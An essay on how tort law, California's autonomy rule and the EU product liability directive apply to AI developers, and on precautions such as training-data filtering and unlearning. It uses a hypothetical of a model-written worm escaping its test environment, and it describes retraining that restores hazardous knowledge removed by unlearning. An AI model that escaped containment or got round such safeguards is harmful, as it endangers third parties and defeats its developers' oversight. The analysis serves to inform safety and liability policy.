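# How AI developers can reduce their liability for harm to third parties: design changes, alignment research and testing

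## What an AI developer can be made to pay for

People harmed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system can sue the company that developed it. If they win, a court will order the company to pay damages, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to prevent the harm. The plaintiff may be a customer or a third party, someone who never bought the system, never agreed to its terms of use and perhaps never knew that it existed. A developer can lower the chance or size of such harm by taking what lawyers call precautions, such as filtering a chatbot's answers or testing a system for months before release. Which precautions a developer should take depends partly on engineering and partly on which harms it would have to pay for.

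An AI developer's liability for harm to third parties falls mostly under tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible. In the United States, judges made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers four grounds on which a developer might owe damages: negligence (the broadest of the four), product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety).

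### Negligence

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example that can illustrate all four. Researchers at an AI company prompt a powerful model to write a computer worm while assessing it. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose that it wrecks a medical clinic's computers.

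The clinic has no contract with the company, but it doesn't need one, because a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. That duty is broad for bodily injury and property damage but much narrower for emotional distress and purely financial loss. In most states, for example, a pharmacy next door that lost a week's business because the clinic had closed would recover nothing. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should widen the duty when a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

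Next the clinic must show a breach, meaning that the company's care fell short. The worm's escape is not enough to prove this. Jurors compare what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done in its place, and courts often ask whether the missing precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent (the Hand test). Breaking a safety statute or falling below the standards that other firms in the industry follow counts heavily against a defendant, but meeting those standards is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

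To prove causation, the clinic must show two things. The first is that its computers would have survived if the company had taken proper care. The claim fails if the worm would have escaped from a well-built test environment too. The second is that the harm was of a foreseeable kind, a requirement that lawyers call proximate cause. A company that asked its model for a worm would struggle to argue that a worm attack was unforeseeable. Other plaintiffs will find causation much harder to prove. Someone whose bank password was stolen by a criminal using AI may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, let alone whose model it was.

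Finally, the clinic must have suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate, such as wrecked computers. If the company had caught the worm before it did any damage, it would owe the clinic nothing in tort, however careless it had been.

A good precaution makes harm less likely. Under negligence law, it also makes a court less likely to find the developer at fault if harm occurs anyway.

### Strict liability and product liability

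Under strict liability the second of those benefits disappears, because the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Courts impose strict liability for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. A person hit by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite, or bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger, can claim without proving carelessness. The law professor Weil, who gives these standard examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) belongs on the list.

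Judges deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and therefore subject to strict liability, consider how great its risks are, how far reasonable care can reduce them, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. Training frontier models is uncommon, since only a handful of firms do it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts are reluctant to add activities to the list and usually refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after it has left the manufacturer's hands. This second obstacle seems to matter less if a model causes harm while the developer is still testing it or using it in-house.

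Product liability applies to those who make or sell defective products, and bystanders can generally sue under it as well as buyers. It is often described as strict, but in practice it mixes strict and fault-like rules, and the mix varies by state. A product can be defective in its design. Many courts decide this by weighing the design's dangers against its usefulness, and they often expect the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, a safer version that the maker could feasibly have built. Other courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A product can also be defective because it lacked an adequate warning of a risk that the maker knew about or should have known about.

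A third kind of defect is the manufacturing flaw, such as a cracked bottle, but this category fits AI badly. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, published by a body of American judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts influential restatements of the law, explains that the current restatement treats product malfunctions as departures from the intended design, on the assumption that virtually all of them begin as manufacturing flaws. A language model can misbehave badly even when every copy is exactly as the developer made it. Product liability also has a malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without evidence of the precise flaw. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts bring a similar doctrine into negligence. This would help plaintiffs considerably, because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's act to a particular fault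 in its training.

All of this assumes that a model is a product, which American courts have not settled. Product liability doctrine developed around mass-produced physical goods. A model is software, most customers use it as a remote service, and its output is often text, which courts have been wary of treating like a faulty machine. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on software generally, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it is built into a physical one. They still saw a real possibility that some states would decide otherwise for AI. A developer therefore cannot know in advance whether a jury will ask if it was careful or if a safer design was available, so it is prudent to prepare for both questions.

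### Damages, and who pays them

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings, damaged property and pain. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but not for ordinary carelessness. California, for instance, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include conscious disregard of other people's safety. A developer that knew of a danger and did nothing is therefore more exposed to punitive damages than one that overlooked it. Courts can also issue injunctions, which order a defendant to change what it does.

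Several parties often contribute to the harm. Suppose a business turns a developer's model into a customer-service agent, and a criminal uses the agent to break into a stranger's accounts. The criminal is liable, but may be untraceable or penniless. The business owes its own duty of care, and if it had removed the developer's safeguards, a jury might assign it most of the fault. In most states the jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, but states differ on whether the plaintiff may collect the full damages from any one defendant. California allows this for economic losses such as medical bills, but each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. The developer and the business can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but their contract does not bind the stranger.

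The developer's best argument in such a case is that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation. Modern courts tend to accept that argument only where the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have themselves publicly warned of serious misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore expect many, but not all, courts to let juries decide whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society, and states may divide over AI in the same way.

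### California's autonomy rule and the EU directive

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" may not assert as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers, businesses that fine-tune a model and businesses that only run one.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted, which seems right. The section does not create strict liability, and the plaintiff still has to prove a case under the ordinary rules. It expressly lets the defendant dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. In the worm example, the company could not argue that the model acted by itself and that nobody at the company was responsible, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen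 what the model did. The dispute is then about what the developer knew or should have found out, which makes testing more important.

The European Union has answered the question that American courts have left open. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, replaces the product liability rules of 1985. It covers stand-alone software, including software as a service and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*), and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

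The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Disclosure rules and presumptions make this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply with the order, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the defendant may rebut this presumption.

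A manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, if the defect arose from obeying a legal requirement, or if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Member states may, under certain conditions, withhold that last defence. A manufacturer can also plead that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect lies in software, an update or a missing safety update that remained within its control. It cannot reduce what it owes by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage, whereas the American practice is to divide fault by percentages.

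Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and damage to data that they do not use for work at all. The clinic in the worm example therefore could not claim. Even a private victim of that worm might fail, because the company had not yet put the model on the market. Claims for such harm fall under each country's ordinary fault law. The separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

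The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. They take effect through national statutes, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for those statutes, so in October 2026 governments still had two months to finish them. A developer selling across Europe will have to read each country's statute, most importantly to see whether it keeps the defence about scientific knowledge.

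### The scale of the pressure

The best recent measure of what design-based claims can cost is a social media case. On 25 March 2026, a California jury found Meta and Google negligent in a suit by a young woman who became a compulsive user of Instagram and YouTube as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, and Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Meta was to pay 70% of the total.

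In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, she rejected the companies' defense under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, because the claims concerned the companies' own design choices. Both companies said they would appeal. Six million dollars is trivial to either of them, but Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports more than 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If every state case ended in a $6 million award, the total would be near $20 billion, though many will surely end in less or nothing.

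Meta settled with the states on 26 August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland. Published totals range from $16.68 billion to $18 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives "up to $17 billion" over ten years. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, puts the firm commitment at $12.1 billion or more, with a further $5 billion due only if rivals adopt comparable protections. The $18 billion in some headlines includes a separate settlement of more than $1 billion with Texas. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, although some early reports describe it as awaiting court approval.

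Spread over ten years, $12.1 billion is $1.21 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor with wide access to the company. These terms may burden Meta more than the money. A firm that delays a design change can end up paying damages and still having to make the change, on terms its opponents helped to write.

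The settlement is weaker evidence about tort law than its size suggests, because the states sued mainly under consumer-protection and children's privacy statutes and Meta continues to deny wrongdoing. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* also says the deal creates no legal precedent. As of early October 2026, no court appears to have ruled, after hearing the evidence, on whether the developer of a frontier model took reasonable care. Suits over chatbots and over AI agents that escaped their test environments may produce the first such rulings. Until then, a developer has to estimate its liability from the general rules and from other industries.

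### Three families of precaution

To reduce this exposure, a developer can change the architecture of its systems, fund alignment research (work on making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend), or test its systems before releasing them or using them internally. "Architecture" here means any lasting design choice, though engineers usually use the word only for the layout of a neural network. The choice may be in the model, such as which data to leave out of training, or in the product around it, such as an age check or a limit on what an agent may do without a person's approval.

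## When the law says a precaution was worth its cost

A person who sues an AI developer for negligence will usually name a precaution the developer could have taken but didn't, such as running a filter or testing for another month. Almost any harm looks preventable after an accident, but no company can take every precaution. Courts therefore need a way to decide which omissions were careless, and the best-known one comes from a dispute over a sunken barge.

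### The Hand test

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, was tied up at a pier in New York Harbor. A tug's crew moving other barges nearby failed to secure the *Anna C*'s lines properly. Six barges broke adrift, and the *Anna C* ran into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The man employed to look after the barge had left the previous afternoon. It sank, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

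Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) made a barge owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this original form of the Hand test, an owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L.

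Hand put no figures on any of the three. He pointed out that a barge is more likely to break loose in a storm or a crowded harbor, and that wartime traffic kept the barges around this one constantly on the move. He also counted the bargee's loss of freedom as part of the burden, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He ruled that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had a good excuse for being away, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and thought that custom might settle it.

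For an AI developer, the burden of a filter would include the computing bill, the engineers' time and the legitimate requests it blocks by mistake. The loss would include foreseeable harm to everyone the system puts at risk.

Care also comes in degrees, so the useful comparison is usually between the cost of one more precaution and the further harm it would prevent. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) models this choice with x as spending on care, p(x) as the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h as the harm an accident would cause. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm that remains. This total falls as long as another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and it is lowest where the last dollar prevents exactly a dollar's worth, or −p′(x)h = 1.

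Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 billion harm. A filter costing $40 million a year would cut the chance to 1%, and adding a second filter at the same price would cut it to 0.7%.

| Filters in place | Yearly cost of filters | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $100m |
| First only | $40m | 1% | $50m | $90m |
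| Both | $80m | 0.7% | $35m | $115m |

The first filter costs $40 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a developer without it is careless. The second also costs $40 million but prevents only $15 million, so a reasonable developer can do without it. Looking at the two as a package could hide this. If the second filter cost $20 million, the pair would cost $60 million and prevent $65 million, which seems to pass, yet the second would still cost $5 million more than it saved. (Precautions can also overlap or depend on each other, which complicates the sums.)

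A plaintiff who passes the Hand test must still prove causation. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) explains that this means showing causation is more than 50% likely. If a filter would have halved the risk, it would have prevented half of the accidents, so the statistics alone give exactly a 50% chance that it would have prevented the plaintiff's, which is not enough. The obvious way to get stronger evidence is to test whether the filter blocks the actual attack.

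### Custom and its limits

Courts rarely get figures this exact, so they also look at what other firms do. The 1932 tugboat case shows how much weight they give to this. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather without stopping, and each lost a barge in the gale that followed. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater, and the masters who testified had heard a radio forecast. The two tugs also had radios, but these belonged to the crew and did not work.

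In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner argued that the trade had not yet generally adopted radios. Hand (1932) answered that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry can lag behind, and some precautions are so imperative that universal neglect does not excuse omitting them. Lawyers quote that passage most often, though Hand did not need to go so far. He found no settled custom, because one towing line supplied its tugs with radios and the others left the matter to their crews. Since some had thought radios necessary, he could simply say that they were right and the others too slack.

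The narrower ground may matter more for frontier AI, where there are only a few firms to compare. Once one adopts an affordable safeguard, a plaintiff can ask why the others did not.

Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers differently, by the customs of their profession. If the profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough to meet the standard. Choi suggests that this standard might suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonableness, because their practices change quickly and experts disagree about them. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable conduct, and experts would have to state in court what the industry's practice is. But a handful of competing companies could largely set the standard for their own liability, which is what Hand refused to allow. Even in medicine, courts have sometimes overridden professional custom. Go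 Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a record of later decisions that cite the case, mentions a 1974 ruling in Washington State that held eye doctors negligent for not giving a younger patient a glaucoma test that their profession did not routinely require.

### The reasonable alternative design

Product liability has its own version of the Hand formula's balancing test. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the 1998 restatement moved design defects from strict liability towards weighing risk against usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Courts that follow the restatement compare the harm a reasonable alternative design would have avoided with that design's extra cost and any loss of usefulness.

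A court examines the developer's conduct in a negligence case and the product itself in a design case. A negligence plaintiff can therefore complain that the developer skipped a test, ignored an employee's warning or took a month to act on a user's report. In a design case, the product might be defective even if the developer tested it for a year, or happen to be sound even if the developer did no testing.

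In the filter example, the plaintiff's alternative design would be the same model with the first filter switched on, and an expert would have to show that this version blocks the attack and remains useful. The developer would reply with evidence of the legitimate requests the filter refuses. Plaintiffs who can't afford experts will find it hard to prove their case this way, although courts that ask what an ordinary consumer would expect may not require an alternative design.

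Courts look for a safer version of the product, so delaying its sale will not ordinarily count as an alternative design. If a model causes harm while still inside the company, before anyone has bought or used it, a design claim may not be available, and the injured person will have to rely on negligence or strict liability.

Choi is uneasy about the remaining difference between product liability and negligence. Product liability treats the product as faulty, apart from the people who made it, which may encourage AI companies to release a model and then deny responsibility for what users do with it.

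### How carefully, and how much

Under both tests, a court compares the precautions a developer took with others it could have taken. It seldom asks whether the developer should have been doing the dangerous activity at all, or doing so much of it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) made this distinction central to the economics of accidents. A driver chooses how carefully and how much to drive, but courts check speed and attention, not mileage. Because a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, he has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip.

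The same thing happens when the injurer is a business. If careful taxi drivers don't have to pay for accidents that injure pedestrians, their fares can leave out that cost. The lower fares attract more passengers, which means more trips and more accidents. Strict liability would add the cost of those accidents to the fare.

Courts leave mileage out, according to Shavell, because judging it would mean deciding how far each person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce, and they are poorly equipped to do either.

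In the filter example, negligence and strict liability lead the AI developer to take the same precaution if it can pay any damages, courts make no mistakes, and a careless developer pays for all the harm it causes. Under negligence, the developer installs the first filter for $40 million and owes nothing for the 1% risk that remains. Under strict liability, it installs the same filter because its total expected cost is $90 million, compared with $100 million or $115 million for the other options. The remaining $50 million of expected harm falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

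Now suppose the model earns $80 million a year after running costs but before the cost of the filter. Under negligence, the developer keeps $40 million and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $10 million a year, so it has a reason to delay the release or to offer the model only to customers who pose less risk.

The developer also has a reason to pay for research. Suppose that spending $10 million a year to study the model's failures would halve the remaining risk. Expected damages would fall by $25 million, and the model would become worth releasing, with an expected profit of $5 million. Under negligence, the same research earns the developer nothing unless a court would have found the developer careless for not doing it. That seems unlikely if the benefit was uncertain beforehand. Choi expects courts to require developers to be familiar with commonly used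 techniques, but not to adopt cutting-edge research.

Shavell himself concluded that the problem with mileage arises only because courts leave it out of the standard of care, so the same problem affects anything else they leave out. His examples include a firm's research into safety technology and, from 2005, how often a driver checks the mirror, which no court can observe. Negligence therefore works best for precautions that leave evidence and that a court can compare with an alternative, such as an age check, a filter or a standard test. It works less well for how closely an engineer pays attention, or for a decision to train a smaller model.

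The argument for strict liability has limits even in theory. If the injurer always pays, potential victims have less reason to protect themselves, though this matters little when the victims are strangers going about their ordinary lives. Weil also acknowledges that a developer may underinvest in safety research even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes, because rivals can use a published method for making models safer without paying for it.

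Courts generally reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, so they could exclude AI from it as AI use becomes widespread. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) rejects that condition, and the objection seems right for AI. If hundreds of firms trained frontier models, the total danger would probably be greater, yet the present rule would make the case for strict liability weaker.

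### The dispute over strict liability

Weil thinks negligence law will require too little of AI companies. Before GPT-5's release, he predicted that if OpenAI did all the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations, a court would be unlikely to hold it liable when someone broke through the model's safeguards and ran a huge internet scam. He thought OpenAI would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. He compares the case to hitting a pedestrian with a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk.

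His prediction is most convincing where nobody knew of a better safeguard, because the plaintiff then can't name a missing precaution and is really objecting to the model's release. It is less convincing where the engineers knew of a weakness and could have fixed it affordably. If the company argues that it followed industry practice, the plaintiff has a good answer in *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that following industry custom does not by itself rule out negligence.

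Weil's remedy is strict liability. In his view AI developers impose risks on outsiders without paying for them, and they know more than any court or regulator about how to reduce those risks. If they had to pay for the harm whatever care they took, they would look for new precautions as well as adopting the familiar ones. They would also consider holding a model back. Weil told the podcaster Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a company that sees even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction should wait six months for better tools to study the model. He adds that strict liability is easier to apply, because the court need not decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. (For harms too large for any company to pay, he would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.)

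Choi questions the assumption that developers know how to prevent a harm at a sensible cost. If they do not, making them pay for the harm will not draw out hidden expertise, and liability only penalizes them for releasing the system. He accepts that people who think AI is not ready for release should still prefer strict liability. Weil is at least partly in that group, since he thinks delay is often the right result.

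Van der Merwe and his co-authors see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until meaningful regulation arrives, according to Weil (2024), who replies to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. They doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms, and they worry that courts will adapt too slowly and that some developers will proceed regardless of their potential liability. They also fear that strict liability would hinder innovation, partly because AI may bring benefits to society that its developers cannot charge for.

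The filter example supports that last objection. Suppose the model also brings $30 million a year in benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. Its total benefit is then $110 million against costs and expected harm of $90 million, so society is better off with it. But the developer still earns only $80 million and, under strict liability, would not release it. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than letting the developer leave its victims uncompensated. This would be fairer to the victims, but it depends on a government that can recognise the benefits and will pay for them.

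Weil says van der Merwe and colleagues agree with him that only strict liability would give developers a reason to look for safety measures beyond the established ones. Regulation is good at making every firm adopt a known safeguard but poor at getting firms to invent new ones. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the greater danger is that firms neglect known precautions or that adequate ones don't exist.

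Ball worries more broadly that lawsuits could halt America's recent growth, much of which he credits to software, an industry that has largely escaped tort liability. He points out that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media all enjoyed some legal protection. These examples show that innovative industries often receive such protection, but not that they would have failed without it. He nevertheless doubts that AI developers can keep their present freedom, and considers several compromises. One would protect any company that followed the industry's best practices, while other companies could try something different and rely on insurance. That would reverse *The T.J. Hooper*, because a developer that followed industry custom would be protected even if the custom was inadequate.

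Ball's more ambitious proposal is that AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract, with their own AI systems negotiating the terms. In return, the companies would receive a shield from tort claims. This could work well between the two parties, but third parties injured by the system would not have agreed to the contract. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for them. For the shield to be fair to third parties, lawmakers would have to make such terms compulsory and probably set the amounts.

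Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general tort law can already deal with AI, and that hurried legislation tends to favour large incumbents and become outdated. Under this approach, judges would work out the standard of care case by case, as Hand did for barges and tugs. American law is mostly following this course, but developers must wait for the first judgments to learn what care the law requires.

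### When nobody knows the odds

The filter example assumed that everyone knew the chance and size of the harm. In a real trial, the two sides would call experts who disagreed. If the possible harm is $5 billion, a $40 million filter passes the Hand test only if it cuts the yearly chance of that harm by more than 0.8 percentage points. One expert might estimate a reduction of one point, making the filter worth $50 million a year, while another might estimate a hundredth of a point, making it worth $500,000 a year.

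The test can still give a clear result at the extremes. A precaution that costs $100,000 is worth its cost under either estimate, and one that costs $200 million is not under either. This may be why Hand could decide the tugboat case without figures. A radio cost so little, and the danger to a string of heavy barges was so obvious, that no realistic estimate would have changed the result. AI developers are most likely to be faulted in court for leaving out cheap precautions.

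Cases are harder when the precaution is expensive and the size of the harm is uncertain. Ball observes that there are hardly any quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. If one expert expects a loss of $1 billion and another expects $1 trillion, a court could justify almost any verdict by picking one figure and multiplying it by a guessed probability.

A court must decide even when the figures are missing. In practice it asks the jury what a reasonable developer would have done, and the jurors rely on evidence they can assess, such as what the company knew, whether it broke a statute, what its competitors did and how difficult the precaution would have been. The most persuasive evidence in the tugboat case was that other captains had faced the same weather and taken shelter. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such impartial expert opinion, formed on the spot and backed by conduct.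 The nearest equivalent for AI would be evidence that a competitor found a similar danger in its own model and delayed the release.

This substitute works less well where experts are deeply divided. Choi gives the example of ordinary software, where long efforts to define reasonable practice have produced rival camps and little evidence that any one method is safer. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI because its developers are few and use similar techniques. But he notes that the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment".

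If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer wins, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Uncertainty therefore tends to protect defendants in negligence cases. But it does not protect a company that could have learned more from an inexpensive test, because the jury may decide that a reasonable developer would have run it.

Some scholars see this uncertainty as a reason to abandon the balancing. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a 1980 article in which Professor Rizzo argued that, in a world of changing technology, courts cannot find the efficient level of care and should prefer strict liability. Courts would then have to establish only what harm occurred and who caused it.

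Under strict liability, the developer still has to estimate the odds of an accident, but it does so beforehand, when it decides how many filters to buy and whether to release the model. Its estimate should be better than a jury's because it has the model, the test results and the staff. This may not help much with the most extreme risks, because Ball reads the evidence as showing that managers tend to avoid thinking about such risks rather than spend money on them.

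## Changing the model itself

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Pretraining on a vast collection of documents gives the model most of its knowledge, and fine-tuning on a smaller collection then shapes how it answers. A developer can make the model safer by changing the documents used in pretraining, where the model stores dangerous knowledge, or how it reasons. A plaintiff could present any of these changes as a reasonable alternative design if the change worked, was affordable and was available when the developer built the model.

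### Filtering the training data

A model can provide little information about a dangerous subject if its training data contained none. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained the models from scratch on the rest.

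Their filter worked in two steps. A simple program checked each document against a list of suspicious terms and passed any with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining collection. A small classifier then assessed the rest and discarded those it rated as dangerous. The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the program had flagged, about 8% of the collection.

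The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats. On questions without a list of possible answers, they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to retrain the models on the missing material. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such retraining, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). Retraining on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

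O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps is not very many, because anyone able to run a hundred can probably run more. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good material. The fairly harmless documents and questions they borrowed for their experiments had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

When testers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it much as the unfiltered one could. Someone who already has a dangerous document can therefore still get help with it, though they may need the model less. Filtering also seems to do little to change a model's tendencies, as opposed to its knowledge. In other researchers' experiments, models that had never seen toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. A filter might therefore protect a developer against claims over a weapons attack, but probably not against claims that its chatbot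 encouraged a user to self-harm.

The computing for filtering is cheap compared with the rest of the project. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) estimates that one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At 1%, filtering for a $300 million run would cost $3 million, and the share should fall as models grow, because the filter's work depends on the number of documents, not the size of the model. The bigger drawback may be the useful material the filter throws away. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are actually dangerous. A company that sells to vaccine researchers might notice the loss even if general tests do not show it.

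Filtering pretraining data is the change to the model that a plaintiff could most easily present as feasible today. Shilov and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly filter this data, although O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details. As with the tugboats' radios, a developer that didn't filter would have to explain why its competitors thought it worthwhile. The plaintiff would still need to prove that the attacker relied on knowledge the filter would have removed. Once the model exists, filtering means paying for pretraining again, so a court is unlikely to see it as a cheap fix for a danger the developer discovered later.

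### Unlearning after training

Unlearning, the cheaper repair, is further training intended to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. One widely used method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and keeps that activity close to what it was before when it processes anything else.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied RMU to Qwen3.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, where guessing would earn 25%, and its score on a broad knowledge test did not change. After they fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, leaving out life-science material, its hazardous biology score rose back to 78.3%.

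Other researchers have reported similar results. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models treated with several established methods quickly recovered the lost knowledge. A newer method slowed the recovery but did not match retraining without the material. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that targeted retraining can often recover the knowledge. The usual explanation is that unlearning suppresses the knowledge but leaves much of it in the weights.

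Unlearning can also damage knowledge that developers did not mean to erase. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found gaps in harmless subjects, some close to the erased material and some unrelated to it, that standard tests had missed. One reason, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, is that the harmless questions in those tests are too far removed from the erased subject to reveal damage near it. Cruder methods do obvious harm. One of the nine methods that Jin and colleagues tried reduced Qwen3.5's score on hazardous knowledge to chance and its score on school mathematics problems to zero.

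Outsiders cannot retrain a model kept on a company's own servers without permission, so it matters less that retraining can restore the unlearned knowledge. A plaintiff suing such a company could plausibly argue that unlearning was an affordable safer design, especially when combined with filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues added a related method, circuit breaking, to their filtered models, the models mostly failed to use the dangerous passages that testers supplied. But every defence they tried failed when testers combined different kinds of attack.

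### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering and unlearning take knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Several groups have instead tried storing such knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can detach. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the original method. During training, each document leads to many small corrections to the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these corrections, so that documents on a chosen subject mainly change one reserved region. Deleting that region should remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

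Shilov and colleagues refined the method and tested it by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Training on biology articles could change only the reserved region, and the researchers switched that region off for some of the other articles so that the model learned to work without it. The method made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient, which would cost $15 million to $18 million on a $300 million run. After deletion, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, the same as a strictly filtered model and seven times as many as a model treated with RMU.

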